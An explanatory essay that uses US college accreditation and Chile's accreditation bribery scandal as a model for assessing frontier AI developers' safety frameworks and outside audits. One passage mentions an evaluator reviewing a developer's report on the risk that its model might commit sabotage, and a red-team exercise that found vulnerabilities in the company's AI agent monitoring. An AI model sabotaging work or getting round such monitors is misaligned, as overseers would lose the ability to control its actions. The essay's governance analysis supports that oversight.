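# Higher education accreditation as a model for assessing frontier AI developers

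## How college accreditation works and what AI safety frameworks share with it

Accreditation is how colleges in the United States and many other countries get and keep a formal judgement that they meet an acceptable standard. In the US, an accreditor, usually a private body, sets standards for colleges or degree programmes and decides which ones meet them. The U.S. Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States* explains that the country has no education ministry to do this instead. A college writes a study of itself, staff from other colleges check it, and the accreditor's governing board votes.

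Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun a process that superficially resembles college accreditation. They publish policies on dangerous capabilities and write reports assessing their models against those policies, and some let outsiders examine the reports. Colleges have gone through accreditation for roughly a century, so there is a long record of where it works and where it fails.

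### One review from start to finish

Harlow College, an imaginary college in Georgia, is due to have its accreditation renewed, a process called "reaffirmation". Its accreditor is the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges (SACSCOC). Central Piedmont Community College, a real college, has the same accreditor. Its *SACSCOC On-Site Visit* gives a timetable that starts with an advisory visit in August 2022 and ends with the board's decision in June 2024. Harlow can expect its reaffirmation to take about the same 22 months.

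Accreditation starts with standards that accreditors develop with colleges. These cover areas such as curricula, faculty, finances and student achievement. Ithaka S+R's *Regional Accreditation Standards*, which compares the seven accreditors whose colleges enrol over 95 percent of students at accredited institutions, counts 18 standards for one accreditor and 182 for another.

Harlow's staff then write the self-study, the report in which a college assesses itself against those standards. Colleges submit SACSCOC's version 15 months before the decision. Under SACSCOC's *Reaffirmation Process*, the college's chief executive and its accreditation liaison must both sign it, certifying that the self-assessment was "thorough, honest, and forthright". One SACSCOC standard requires a college to publish goals for student achievement and to document its success with several measures. Suppose Harlow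 has supplied five years of graduation rates but no goal.

In April a committee of peers, normally a chair and eight to ten others, meets in Atlanta to read Harlow's file and those of one or two similar colleges. None of them has visited Harlow's campus yet. They and the peers who visit later make up the peer review team, all staff of other colleges who volunteer, generally without pay. The committee marks the achievement standard as unmet in a preliminary report to Harlow and the visiting committee. Harlow adds the missing goal in what SACSCOC's *Directions for Reaffirmation Report* (2019) calls a Focused Report. It also submits a plan, of at most 75 pages plus supporting documents, for improving some aspect of student learning or success.

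The October visit lasts four days. The visitors interview people, inspect documents and settle the questions that the Atlanta readers left open. They accept Harlow's new goal. In the finance office, however, they hear about a budget deficit that the self-study had mentioned only in passing, and they write it up as a problem. Visits are meant to find such problems, since the Atlanta readers had only the documents that Harlow chose to send. Harlow may reply in writing before the case goes further. Federal law gives every college that right before an accreditor takes action against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (2024).

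The peer review team's report and Harlow's reply go to the commission, the accreditor's governing body, which SACSCOC calls its Board of Trustees. The team has no vote. A standing committee of the board makes a recommendation, an executive council reviews it, and the full board, which meets twice a year, decides. In June the board reaffirms Harlow's accreditation and orders a further report on the deficit. Harlow will also submit annual reports, and it will need a review if it changes owner or opens a branch campus. The next full review may be up to ten years away.

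Other accreditors vary the routine. The *2023 Handbook of Accreditation* of the WASC Senior College and University Commission (WSCUC), which originated in California and the Pacific, sets out six steps over about two years. Peer teams send the commission a confidential recommendation, and the college's representatives may appear in person before a panel of commissioners. WSCUC then publishes both its decision letter and the team's report. The journal Education Next reported that colleges have estimated the cost of a review at over $1 million, mostly in staff time.

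### The ladder of sanctions

A commission has several choices between approval and expulsion. Its formal penalties are called sanctions, and WSCUC's are typical.

| Step | What the commission has found | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of concern (not yet a sanction) | The college meets the standards but may soon fail one if current trends continue | A special visit, typically within four years |
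| Warning | The college fails one or more standards | Two years |
| Probation | The failures are significant | Two years |
| Order to show cause | Noncompliance is substantial, or progress after a year or more on warning or probation is too small | One year, in which the college must prove why it should stay accredited |
| Withdrawal | The college is out of compliance with one or more standards | Takes effect on a date the commission sets; the college may appeal |

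The steps need not follow in this order. A college keeps its accreditation at every step except the last, though it must announce the sanction on its own homepage. If the college has not complied by the deadline, the commission can grant an extension of up to two years "for good cause," provided that the college has made significant progress and has a plan for the rest. WSCUC does not count promises as evidence of compliance. SACSCOC (2019) limits monitoring and sanctions to a combined four consecutive years and also puts the burden of proof on the college. The terms can mislead outsiders. For example, "Notice" is a sanction in *Sanctions, Show-Cause Orders and Adverse Actions*, the policy of the Higher Learning Commission (HLC) in the Midwest.

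Colleges seldom lose their accreditation. The Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA) reported that in 2022–23 the accreditor WSCUC kept 57 colleges accredited after a comprehensive review, 25 of them with required follow-up. In the same year WSCUC issued eight notices or warnings, one probation and one order to show cause, and withdrew no college's accreditation. Rounds (2025) recounts in *Q&A* how another accreditor, in New England, put Bay State College on probation in 2022 for failing two standards and withdrew its accreditation the next year, citing falling enrolment and a budget deficit.

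### From voluntary membership to federal gatekeeper

The first associations of colleges formed in the late nineteenth century because nobody agreed on where secondary school ended and college began, and some secondary schools called themselves colleges. Members paid dues and worked towards common standards for things like library and faculty size. In return, they could advertise their membership to students. In the early twentieth century, a college that disliked the terms could stay out and lose little except the right to advertise membership.

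The GI Bill of 1944 paid for veterans' education, and fly-by-night schools opened to collect the payments. Congress responded in 1952 by tying the next round of veterans' aid to accreditation, and the federal education office began to keep a list of accreditors it trusted. The Higher Education Act of 1965 extended the same condition to new grants and loans for students in general. The Act contained few if any criteria for the accreditors themselves until 1992, when Congress added detailed ones after concern about fraud and abuse among for-profit schools.

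Ithaka S+R put the federal student aid that depends on accreditation at over $120 billion a year. A college may operate without accreditation, and the law describes the accreditors' membership as voluntary. Veterans Education Success' *Understanding College Accreditation's Current Weaknesses Through a Historical Lens* (2026) treats this as a contradiction, and it is hard to disagree, since most colleges could not survive without the aid. A private accrediting commission cannot close a college, but its vote carries great weight because it can cut off the students' federal grants and loans.

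States, the Education Department and accreditors together decide which colleges can receive federal aid. The states license colleges to operate and are responsible for consumer protection. The department checks that colleges have the finances and administration to handle federal aid, and accreditors judge the quality of the education. The department also approves the accreditors, a step called recognition, and a college can receive aid only if a recognised accreditor has accredited it.

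Before the 2026 federal rule on accreditors, recognition lasted for up to five years, and renewing it was much like the review of a college. The accreditor filed an application showing how it met the legal criteria. The Department of Education invited public comment, and its staff made site visits and wrote an analysis, to which the accreditor could reply. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) then considered the case at a public meeting. The Secretary of Education and the presiding officer of each house of Congress each choose six of the committee's 18 members. The committee only gave advice, and a senior department official made the decision. The accreditor could appeal to the Secretary and then go to court.

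Congress deliberately left a large gap in this supervision. Accreditors must have a standard on student achievement, but the Secretary may not prescribe what it contains. Childress and Pisacreta (2026) point out in *Improving Oversight in Higher Education* that the department and NACIQI can therefore ask whether an accreditor has such a standard and follows its own procedures, but cannot require any particular level of performance. Some accredited colleges graduate more than 90 percent of their students, while others, as Rounds notes, graduate fewer than 10 percent.

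The accreditors discussed so far are institutional accreditors, which review whole colleges. Programmatic accreditors review a single degree programme or school. For example, the Higher Learning Commission accredits Ohio State University, and the American Bar Association accredits its law school. Federal aid normally depends on institutional accreditation. Programmatic accreditation matters more to graduates who need a licence or whose employers insist on it. It is also useful because approval of a whole college does not guarantee the quality of any one programme in it.

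### Capture, process standards and outcome standards

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees, or of another party, instead of the public. College accreditation is vulnerable to capture because colleges pay the accreditor's dues and review fees and supply its volunteers, and their employees sit on its board. Education Next cites a 2016 study of 15 large accreditors in which 67 percent of commissioners or board members worked at a college that their agency accredited. Most accreditors make commissioners step aside when their own college is reviewed, but commissioners could still trade favours when reviewing each other's colleges.

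Competition may not help either. Colleges get the same access to aid through any recognised accreditor, so they gain little by picking a strict one, and Veterans Education Success' *Title IV Accreditation Regulatory Capture and Competition* (2026) predicts that more accreditors would mean lower standards. These arrangements make capture likely but don't prove it in any given case. The usual example of capture is the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS). According to New America's *Meet the Would-Be Accreditors Tied to Predatory For-Profit Colleges*, ACICS approved two institutions whose sudden closures left tens of thousands of students without their credentials.

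What an accreditor measures matters as much as whom it answers to. A process standard requires an organisation to have certain procedures, plans, staff or documents. For example, WSCUC requires a college to conduct "periodic reviews of its degree programs", and a college can comply by holding the reviews, whatever they find. An outcome standard requires certain results. The Council on Occupational Education, which accredits career-oriented schools, sets minimum rates for course completion, job placement and licensing exam passes, and a school that misses them must produce a formal action plan.

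Many standards fall in between. WSCUC also expects a college to show that its graduates achieve the "stated learning outcomes", which concerns results, but the college chooses those outcomes itself. Harlow would likewise have set its own missing goal. If it had published a goal of graduating 30 percent of its students, the visitors would have found no figure in the standard's text to show that this was too low. Ithaka S+R found that this is common among the large accreditors, and that few of their standards set a threshold for student performance or attach a consequence to missing it. However, the researchers looked only at the written standards, and a peer team or commission may demand more than the text does.

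### The same routine at an AI developer

A safety framework is a frontier AI developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. For example, a developer might name the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, describe the test results that would show a model has it, and promise not to release such a model without stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what the published frameworks share: testing during training and before and after release, some internal and external oversight, and periodic updates to the policy itself. Unlike most other developers, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, which brings their frameworks closer to outcome standards.

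The framework takes the place of the accreditor's standards, but the developer writes its own. Harlow may choose its graduation goal, but it cannot choose the subjects on which it must satisfy the visitors, or drop one when it becomes inconvenient. The law has begun to narrow this gap. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that they must also publish transparency reports. Developers still choose much of what their frameworks contain.

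A safety report, in which a developer publishes its own account of a model's risks and safeguards, is the closest equivalent to a self-study. Both have the same basic weakness, which is that the author has an interest in the verdict. Safety reports are usually narrower in scope. A report on one model is more like the file that a law school sends to the American Bar Association than like Harlow's account of the whole college, and a company can describe each model carefully and still leave out how it manages itself.

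The counterpart to the peer review team is the outside assessor, an auditor, evaluator or government institute that examines a developer or its models. METR did this several times for the developer Anthropic in 2026. In March it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. This review corresponds to the reading in Atlanta. The same month, METR described an exercise more like a campus visit, in which a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. That is a much harder test than four days of interviews. METR's staff are specialist evaluators and do not come from rival AI companies, so they are not peers in the accreditors' sense.

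The similarity between accreditation and AI safety frameworks ends after the outside assessor's report. At Harlow, the team's findings went to a commission that had to vote on them, and that vote could lead to escalating sanctions and the loss of federal aid. AI has no settled counterpart to that commission. California can impose civil penalties for violations of its law, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), but these differ from a graded series of public findings about whether a company is fit to continue. When OpenAI proposed its own policy framework in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the institutions to do the assessing, and the thresholds they would apply, mostly did not exist yet.

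Nobody appears to have published a proposal to accredit AI developers on the college model. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from aviation and nuclear power. The closest proposals are for audits and private certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims. Under the certification proposals, a government would license private certifiers, which is roughly equivalent to recognizing accreditors. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, most certification proposals would have the developer select and pay its certifier, much as a college selects and pays its accreditor.

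## An accreditor governed by the colleges it reviewed: the case of ACICS

The colleges accredited by the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), many of them for-profit companies, funded it and employed most of its commissioners. ACICS was founded in 1912 and had been federally recognized since 1956, according to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *The Department's Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021). It lost that recognition in 2016, regained it in 2018 and lost it for good in 2022. Its record is a strong argument against letting an industry review itself, though not as strong as it first appears.

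### Corinthian Colleges

Corinthian Colleges ran chains of career schools, including Everest, Heald and WyoTech, and collected around $1.4 billion a year in federal student aid. ProPublica reported that ACICS accredited 35 Corinthian campuses in 2005 and 57 in 2013. In October 2013 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, sued the company for deceiving students. Consumerist's *Failed For-Profit College Operator Ordered To Pay $1.1 Billion For Predatory Practices* (2016) reported that some Corinthian programmes claimed to place 100 percent of their graduates in jobs, but state investigators found lower rates.

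Less than three months after the lawsuit began, Corinthian's executive vice president, Beth Wilson, joined the ACICS commission. The attorney general alleged that Wilson had ordered employees to alter job-placement figures, and Wilson did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment. Wilson left the commission in mid-2014. That year ACICS put a Corinthian campus on its "honor roll", a few months before the Education Department stepped in and Corinthian agreed to close or sell its campuses.

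In April 2015 the department fined Corinthian $30 million for misrepresentation. Less than two weeks later the company shut its last 28 campuses, displacing 16,000 students, as Money reported. Ithaka S+R's *The Problems of Accreditation of For-Profit Institutions* reports that Corinthian had controlled 59 campuses, none of which lost its ACICS accreditation.

California won its case in March 2016. The court ordered $820 million in restitution for students and about $350 million in penalties, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2016). Corinthian was bankrupt by then and contested none of the claims, so the court issued a default judgment, which doesn't require a trial. The judgment settled the company's liability, but nobody tested the allegation about Wilson in a contested hearing.

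Federal officials had not foreseen the trouble either. In 2011 the Education Department told ACICS to report on its compliance with 14 federal criteria. After a committee meeting in June 2013, four months before California sued, the department accepted the report as showing full compliance and renewed ACICS's recognition for three years.

### Recognition lost, restored and lost again

When ACICS next came up for renewal, in 2016, the department's staff found it noncompliant with 21 criteria. They concluded that in many cases ACICS had known of misconduct at its colleges and had failed to deal with it properly or report it. NACIQI, the federal advisory committee on accreditors, voted 10 to 3 to end recognition. The dates and grounds of what followed come from the department's timeline and from its letter terminating recognition for the second time (U.S. Department of Education, 2021).

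| Date | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2016 | Secretary John King withdraws recognition | ACICS fails at least five criteria, on its standards and how it applies and enforces them, and is unlikely to comply within 12 months |
| 23 March 2018 | A federal judge sends the case back to the department | The department ignored relevant evidence that ACICS had submitted |
| 3 April 2018 | Secretary Betsy DeVos restores recognition during a new review | The ruling leaves no final decision in force |
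| 21 November 2018 | DeVos continues recognition | ACICS meets all but two of the 21 criteria and has 12 months to meet the others |
| 2 June 2021 | A senior department official terminates recognition | Twelve findings of noncompliance under seven criteria |
| 19 August 2022 | Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten upholds the termination | ACICS has still not met the criterion on competent, trained reviewers |

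The court based its 2018 ruling on procedure. Two years earlier, the department had asked ACICS for a second set of answers, received tens of thousands of pages and decided the case without considering them. The inspector general found that senior officials had gone ahead after their own staff warned that there was too little time to read the material. The U.S. Department of Education's *Corrected Senior Department Official's Response to ACICS* (2018), by the official who reviewed the case for DeVos, was harsher, calling the episode a strong sign that the department had decided the outcome in advance.

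The inspector general then checked six of the 2018 conclusions and found that the evidence supported all of them. But the department's guidelines barely specified how much evidence was enough, which helps explain why two administrations judged the same accreditor so differently.

The second loss of recognition began partly with a February 2020 USA Today report that could find no evidence of students or faculty at Reagan National University, which ACICS had accredited. The department opened an inquiry, one of four reviews of ACICS that it eventually considered together. Marten's final decision rested on ACICS's continued failure to meet the criterion on competent, trained reviewers, which it had also failed in 2016 and 2018. By then ACICS accredited only 27 schools (Ferguson, 2022), down from about 250 in 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Education Department Establishes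 Enhanced Federal Aid Participation Requirements for ACICS-accredited Colleges*. ACICS (2022) maintained that it had substantially complied on any reasonable reading of the criteria, but it did not appeal and announced that it would dissolve.

The department never withdrew recognition on the ground that college executives ran ACICS, which federal rules allowed. In 2018 DeVos found ACICS noncompliant on conflicts of interest because it had not produced signed conflict-of-interest forms from the members of one review committee. Her reviewing official also complained that a new Ethics Review Board had never met. ACICS had explained that its conflict-of-interest checks were so strong that the board was not needed, which the official called "somewhat circular logic". By 2021 ACICS no longer failed the conflict-of-interest criterion. In practice the federal rule on conflicts was a process standard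 that an accreditor could meet with the right forms, regardless of who sat on its commission.

### Who votes

ACICS had 15 unpaid commissioners at a time. ProPublica looked at everyone who had served since 2010 and found that two-thirds had worked as executives of for-profit colleges while on the commission. One-third came from colleges that were facing consumer-protection lawsuits, investigations by state attorneys general or federal financial monitoring. In 2012, while the founder of Southern Technical College was a commissioner, ACICS put three of the college's campuses on its honor roll. He told ProPublica that any suggestion of favouritism was false.

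ACICS's proportion of insiders was ordinary for an accreditor, though the two studies compared here counted slightly different things. Education Next's figure of 67 percent for insiders at 15 large accreditors comes from Cooper's *Examining Accreditation Commissioners’ Conflicts of Interest* (2016), a study for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Cooper's study counted 221 insiders among 332 commissioners and board members, 113 of them college presidents. The share rises to 80 percent when weighted by the federal aid that each accreditor's colleges receive. ACICS's proportion of insiders therefore cannot explain on its own why ProPublica found that its colleges had the lowest graduation rates of any accreditor's.

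The kind of insiders involved may be a better explanation. Susan Phillips, who chaired the federal advisory committee, told ProPublica that an agency covering at-risk schools will naturally have commissioners from at-risk schools. Commissioners drawn from state universities, religious colleges and community colleges have somewhat different interests from one another. The executives at ACICS mostly came from one industry, and several of their employers faced accusations of inflating job-placement rates.

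Accreditors reply that recusal solves the problem. Albert Gray, then executive director of ACICS, said that commissioners could not sit in on hearings about their own colleges. Barbara Brittingham, who chaired the council of regional accreditors, made a similar argument in a letter to the Wall Street Journal. Cooper answered in *Accreditors’ Conflict of Interest Protections Are Insufficient* that recusal does not stop commissioners from trading favours or from writing the standards that every college must meet.

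ACICS's handling of job-placement rates illustrates the point about standards. According to the department's staff, ACICS promised in 2011 to begin verifying the rates that its colleges reported, and by 2016 it had not explained why this was taking so long. A rule that covers only hearings on a commissioner's own college would have kept Wilson out of a hearing on Corinthian, but it would not have kept Wilson or any other executive out of a discussion about how strictly to check every college's figures. But the delay also has an innocent explanation. The 2018 review noted that few accreditors had a system for verifying placement rates, that graduates often ignore calls from unknown numbers, and that whether a job matches a graduate's field of study is a matter of judgement.

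All the evidence on commissioners' employers is ambiguous in this way, because it shows only that commissioners had an opportunity to be biased. Even the fact that Corinthian kept its accreditation is weak evidence of bias, because accreditors of every kind seldom withdraw accreditation. A stronger test would compare how commissioners with and without a stake voted on similar cases. The records of Chile's accreditation commission come closer to allowing that comparison.

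### Public members

In 1991, two accreditors merged with a trade association that lobbied on behalf of for-profit career schools. The next year, Congress tried to limit insiders' influence by requiring every accreditor to reserve at least a seventh of its commission for members who represent the public. Under the department's definition, a public member may not work for, own, advise or help govern a college that the agency accredits, and may not belong to a trade association connected with the agency. Close relatives of people with any of these ties are also excluded.

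The definition of a public member still admits people with close ties to colleges. Center for American Progress' *Bolstering the Public Voice in Accreditation* examined the 69 public seats at 14 accreditors in January 2019 and judged that 22 were held by people with backgrounds closer to the colleges than to the public. Most of the 22 were retired administrators from colleges that the same accreditor had approved. Two public members at SACSCOC, the southern accreditor, ran associations of private colleges and had lobbied for them. This was legal because neither worked for a college and the associations had no tie to SACSCOC. ACICS reserved 40 percent of its seats for the public, far more than the law required. But one recent chair who held a public seat had also chaired the commission in the early 2000s, while running a college that ACICS accredited.

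The think tank favours tighter rules, and it had to judge from each member's career whether they were "closer to the colleges". However, it sent its classifications to all 14 accreditors for comment, and 12 replied. How members are chosen also matters. At the regional accreditors, the leaders of the member colleges elect them. At five of the seven national accreditors, which mostly oversee for-profit colleges, the commission appoints its own members, so the insiders choose the outsiders.

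### Who pays

Even a commission made up entirely of outsiders would need revenue. Ithaka S+R notes that an accreditor funded by its members' fees, as ACICS was, earns more the more schools it monitors. Ithaka S+R compares such accreditors to bond-rating firms like Moody's, which collect fees from the companies whose securities they rate. Recusal does not help, since the whole organisation, including its staff, depends on the fees.

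In 2016, after Corinthian had gone, ACICS had an operating budget of more than $11 million and a reserve of over $13 million, so it could probably have survived expelling Corinthian earlier. If fees influenced its decisions, the reason was probably less a fear of bankruptcy than a membership body's ordinary reluctance to lose a large member. Fees did become a matter of survival after the 2016 decision, when colleges left for other accreditors. Higher Ed Dive reported that the number of campuses ACICS accredited fell from around 260 in late 2016 to 81 in 2021, and one of the department's findings that year was that the accreditor lacked adequate staff and money.

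Under the department's guidelines, reviewers should consider whether an accreditor's funding sources constrain its financial independence. The 2018 review quoted that line but discussed only whether ACICS had enough money.

### How few people know the field

Accreditors also defend insiders by arguing that outsiders lack the knowledge needed to review a college. The argument has some merit. The Center for American Progress concedes that experienced people can start work at once and find their way through the many documents. But the same few people then move from one accreditor to another. One national accreditor wanted a public member who understood distance education and picked somebody who had served three terms at the distance-education accreditor. ACICS took a public member with a background in nursing education who had just held a similar seat elsewhere. Wilson, too, had chaired another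 accreditor of mostly for-profit schools before joining ACICS. People who move in such a small circle may come to share its assumptions even if no college pays them.

Accreditors are partly responsible for the shortage. ACICS required its public members to have shown an interest in career education, which favours people who have worked in it. The New England accreditor bars anyone who has been active as a professional educator in the past ten years from its public seats, and it still filled all five in 2019 with people from private industry.

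A commission full of insiders did not make ACICS good at reviewing colleges, either. It finally lost recognition on a criterion about expertise. When the department asked it to show that its evaluators had taken a required refresher course, ACICS sent their CVs and a printout of who had registered for a webinar. ACICS was a much smaller organisation by then, so this may be weak evidence of how it reviewed colleges in Corinthian's day. But the most important question at Corinthian was whether graduates really had the jobs that the company claimed, and checking that meant phoning the graduates, which did not take a college executive. ACICS eventually added a reviewer to its site visits to make these calls, with specialists available to advise whether a job matched the course.

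A panel that reviews AI developers could divide the work in the same way. The companies' engineers would explain how a safeguard works, and people with no job, shares or recent career at any developer would hold most of the votes, both on the standards and on individual companies. Staff of rival developers should not count as independent, because every developer gains from a lenient standard. The developers can still pay for the panel if somebody else sets and collects the fee and appoints the members, so that a harsh verdict doesn't put the panel's funding or its members' seats at risk.

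## Chile's accreditation commission before and after votes were recorded

In March 2013, Chile's National Accreditation Commission (CNA) began recording in its minutes how each commissioner voted on each university, after a scandal in which a former president of the commission took bribes. Groups of universities appointed some of the commissioners, so researchers can use the minutes to test whether those commissioners favoured universities in the group that appointed them.

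### Student loans and the fifteen seats

Chile had only eight universities until 1981, when the military government opened higher education to private competitors. Accreditation began later as a voluntary process run by government-appointed experts, and few whole institutions took part. In 2004 the government announced that it would guarantee students' bank loans, but only at accredited institutions. According to *Exploring Conflict of Interest in University Accreditation in Chile* (Barroilhet, Ortiz and colleagues, 2021), this made accreditation practically compulsory and started a two-year argument over who would control it.

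The argument ended in a compromise. A 2006 law created CNA as a public agency with 15 voting commissioners chosen by different groups (CNA, *Comisionados*, 2017).

| Who chose the commissioners | Seats |
|---|---|
| Traditional universities, through their Council of Rectors | 3 |
| Newer private universities | 2 |
| Professional institutes and technical training centres | 2 |
| The national research council | 2 |
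| The government (the chair and an education ministry official) | 2 |
| Student federations | 2 |
| The other commissioners (one member from business, one from a profession) | 2 |

Various kinds of colleges therefore filled seven of the 15 seats, a smaller share than at ACICS. Political bargaining determined how many seats each group received, and the numbers did not reflect how many students or institutions each group had. The law forbade commissioners to represent whoever had chosen them, and its drafters hoped that the rival interests would balance each other. Commissioners could not help select peer reviewers for their own university or vote on its accreditation, but they could vote on every other university in the group that had appointed them.

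The review resembled Harlow's and ended in a majority vote of the commissioners. They also chose how long accreditation would last, from one year for the weakest universities to seven for the best.

Barroilhet Díez (2019), in *Problemas estructurales de la acreditación de la educación superior en Chile*, argues that this design would have caused trouble even with honest commissioners. The guaranteed loans mainly served poorer students whom the selective universities did not admit, and many of them went to weak private universities. If CNA refused to accredit such a university, its students lost their loans. Barroilhet Díez concludes that in its first years CNA put access ahead of quality, and that the bribery scandal drew attention away from this problem.

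### The Universidad del Mar case

Luis Eugenio Díaz joined CNA in January 2007 in one of the two seats for newer private universities, and was its interim president from April 2010 to January 2011. CNA refused to accredit Universidad del Mar, a private university, in December 2007, and the university lost its appeal. It applied again in 2010, while Díaz was in charge.

The prosecutor Carlos Gajardo Pinto later charged Díaz, three university rectors and three universities. According to the indictment, Díaz arranged to meet Universidad del Mar's rector during the review, which CNA's rules prohibited, and influenced who was on the peer review team. Two of its five members had joined the list of eligible reviewers only that August, on Díaz's recommendation, and one of them did consulting work with Díaz. The commissioner who presented the case to CNA was close to Díaz and held the other private-university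 seat. On 1 December 2010 CNA accredited the university for two years, although Díaz and that commissioner had pressed for three.

Seven weeks later Díaz's company signed a contract to advise Universidad del Mar on accreditation. The fee was 60 million pesos, then about $120,000, plus a bonus of 15 to 45 million pesos depending on how many years of accreditation the university obtained in its next review. The company received 45 million pesos in 2011 and paid 4 million to the reviewer who had worked with Díaz. Díaz filed three declarations of interest that year and left the contract out of all three. The university could easily afford the fee, since it took in more than 3.5 billion pesos from guaranteed loans in 2011 alone.

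The investigative news site CIPER reported on the contract, and Díaz resigned in March 2012. Gonzalo Zapata, CNA's first executive secretary, told Guzmán in *Gonzalo Zapata, ex secretario ejecutivo de la CNA* that selling training to institutions was incompatible with supervising their quality. In a 2013 speech, *Cuenta Pública CNA 2012*, CNA's new president, Matko Koljatic, apologised to the public and admitted that CNA had allowed commissioners to advise universities on accreditation. The law barred commissioners with a financial tie to a university from taking part in its case, but CNA had read that rule so narrowly that the advice itself seemed acceptable. Koljatic also called the link between accreditation and funding dangerous because it gave universities a reason to corrupt the process.

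In mid-2016 a Santiago court convicted Díaz of bribery, money laundering, influence peddling, revealing secrets and a tax offence. It used a shortened procedure, in which the defendant accepts the prosecution's facts and there is no full trial. *La responsabilidad penal de las personas jurídicas en la jurisprudencia chilena* (Navas and Jaar, 2018) lists a bribery conviction of Universidad del Mar itself in the same case.

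CNA appealed because it wanted the court to find that Díaz had gravely harmed the public interest. The appeal court unanimously refused, Mediabanco reported. The state had closed Universidad del Mar in December 2012, but the judges found nothing in the indictment to show that Díaz had caused the closure, and attributed it to the university's own deficiencies. That seems right, but an honest review in 2010 should have found those deficiencies.

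### From confidential decisions to recorded votes

In 2007 the commissioners agreed unanimously to keep their votes confidential. They reasoned that accreditation was a function of the state, and that a decision should appear to come from CNA as a whole. Secrecy had some merit, since a commissioner whose vote is secret can more easily defy the group that appointed them, but it also left outsiders with no way to check for bias. Barroilhet and colleagues describe CNA's decisions on institutions from 2007 to March 2013 as unanimous. But according to the indictment, CNA accredited Universidad del Mar by a majority, so a decision that looked unanimous from outside could hide a disagreement.

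After the scandal the commissioners agreed to record individual votes. The incoming president announced the change to the press and to Congress, partly so that CNA could not go back on it. By the time of CNA's *Cuenta Pública* (2014), anyone could look up the votes in the minutes on its website. CNA still withheld material that belonged to the universities, such as their strategic plans.

Public voting would probably not have stopped CNA from accrediting Universidad del Mar, although a past president of CNA told Barroilhet and colleagues that it would have. It would have revealed that Díaz supported the university, but the other commissioners would still have voted on bad evidence. They relied on a report from a peer team that Díaz had shaped, and the indictment quotes an email in which the rector wrote that CNA would not have accredited the university if it had known how some of its courses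 were run.

Denials became more common after the change, rising from 8.5 percent of the institutions that applied to 14.3 percent. Barroilhet and colleagues do not treat this as proof that openness made CNA stricter, because the applicants and commissioners differed between the two periods. Weaker applicants or tougher commissioners could have produced the same increase.

CNA changed other things around the same time. It stopped granting one-year accreditations, reasoning that a university could not fix its problems and show results that quickly. This removed an easy compromise in borderline cases. In December 2010, for example, CNA refused to accredit Universidad Pedro de Valdivia, another university in the Díaz case, then accredited it for one year a week later. Koljatic also wanted CNA to pay more attention to results, which it had almost ignored in favour of processes. After the scandal,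 commissioners might have become stricter even if their votes had stayed secret.

### Did commissioners favour their own group?

Barroilhet and colleagues reviewed 406 sets of minutes from March 2013 to October 2016. They found 45 decisions on universities, 25 on traditional universities and 20 on newer private ones. These decisions yielded 181 votes by 29 commissioners, of which 159 were in favour of accreditation. That is about four votes per decision on a commission of 15, so the data cover only part of the membership. They left out commissioners appointed by professional institutes and technical centres, for whom a preliminary analysis had shown no sign of bias.

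They then marked each vote according to whether the commissioner and the university came from the same group, which was true of 48 percent of the votes. They used a logistic regression to estimate how much this match changed the odds of a vote in favour. They tried to separate its effect from the effects of how many years of accreditation the university already had, its enrolment, whether it had at least 5,000 students, how many degrees and technical programmes it offered, and the commissioner's gender.

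| Universities | Votes | Odds ratio for a same-group commissioner (95% confidence interval) | Estimated change in the chance of a vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 181 | 13.5 (2.6 to 70.4) | 15.6 percentage points higher |
| Under 5,000 students | 50 | 26.5 (1.4 to 500.1) | 31.8 percentage points higher |
| 5,000 students or more | 131 | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |

An odds ratio of 13.5 is very large. If a commissioner from the other group had an 80 percent chance of voting for a university (odds of 4 to 1), a commissioner from the university's own group would have a 98 percent chance (odds of 54 to 1). The overall result was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The researchers could not calculate a ratio for the larger universities because all 67 votes by same-group commissioners were in favour.

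The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Only 22 of the 181 votes were against accreditation, which is very few for a model with seven factors, so the confidence intervals are wide. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the model treats every vote as independent, while votes on the same university or by the same commissioner are likely to be related.

Having at least 5,000 students also raised a university's estimated chance of a favourable vote by 21 percentage points. The researchers had expected this, because refusing a large university would cut off loans for many students. US accreditors might be reluctant to refuse larger colleges for the same reason.

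Belonging to the same group had no significant effect on how many years of accreditation a commissioner voted to give. Barroilhet and colleagues suggest that commissioners decided whether to accredit in a different way from how they decided the number of years. That is possible, but the result is also a reason for caution about the main finding. This second analysis counted a vote against accreditation as zero years, so a strong effect on approval might be expected to show up there too.

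A regression of this kind can show that same-group commissioners voted in favour more often than others did, after allowing for the factors in the model, but not why. They may have protected their allies, or commissioners from the other group may have been too harsh on rivals. The traditional universities had a motive for harshness, since enrolment grew by 30 percent at the newer private universities between 2008 and 2013 but by only 4 percent at the traditional public ones. Commissioners may also have sincerely held different ideas of what a good university looks like, in which case a university's chances still depended on who had appointed the people judging it.

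Differences in quality could also explain part of the result, because the model did not include which group the university itself belonged to. Traditional universities had three seats and newer ones had two, and more traditional universities came up for a decision, so same-group votes probably involved traditional universities more often. If these universities were better in ways that the model's other factors missed, some of the apparent favouritism was a fair judgement of quality. The study also cannot show whether openness reduced bias, because there are no individual votes from before 2013 to compare.

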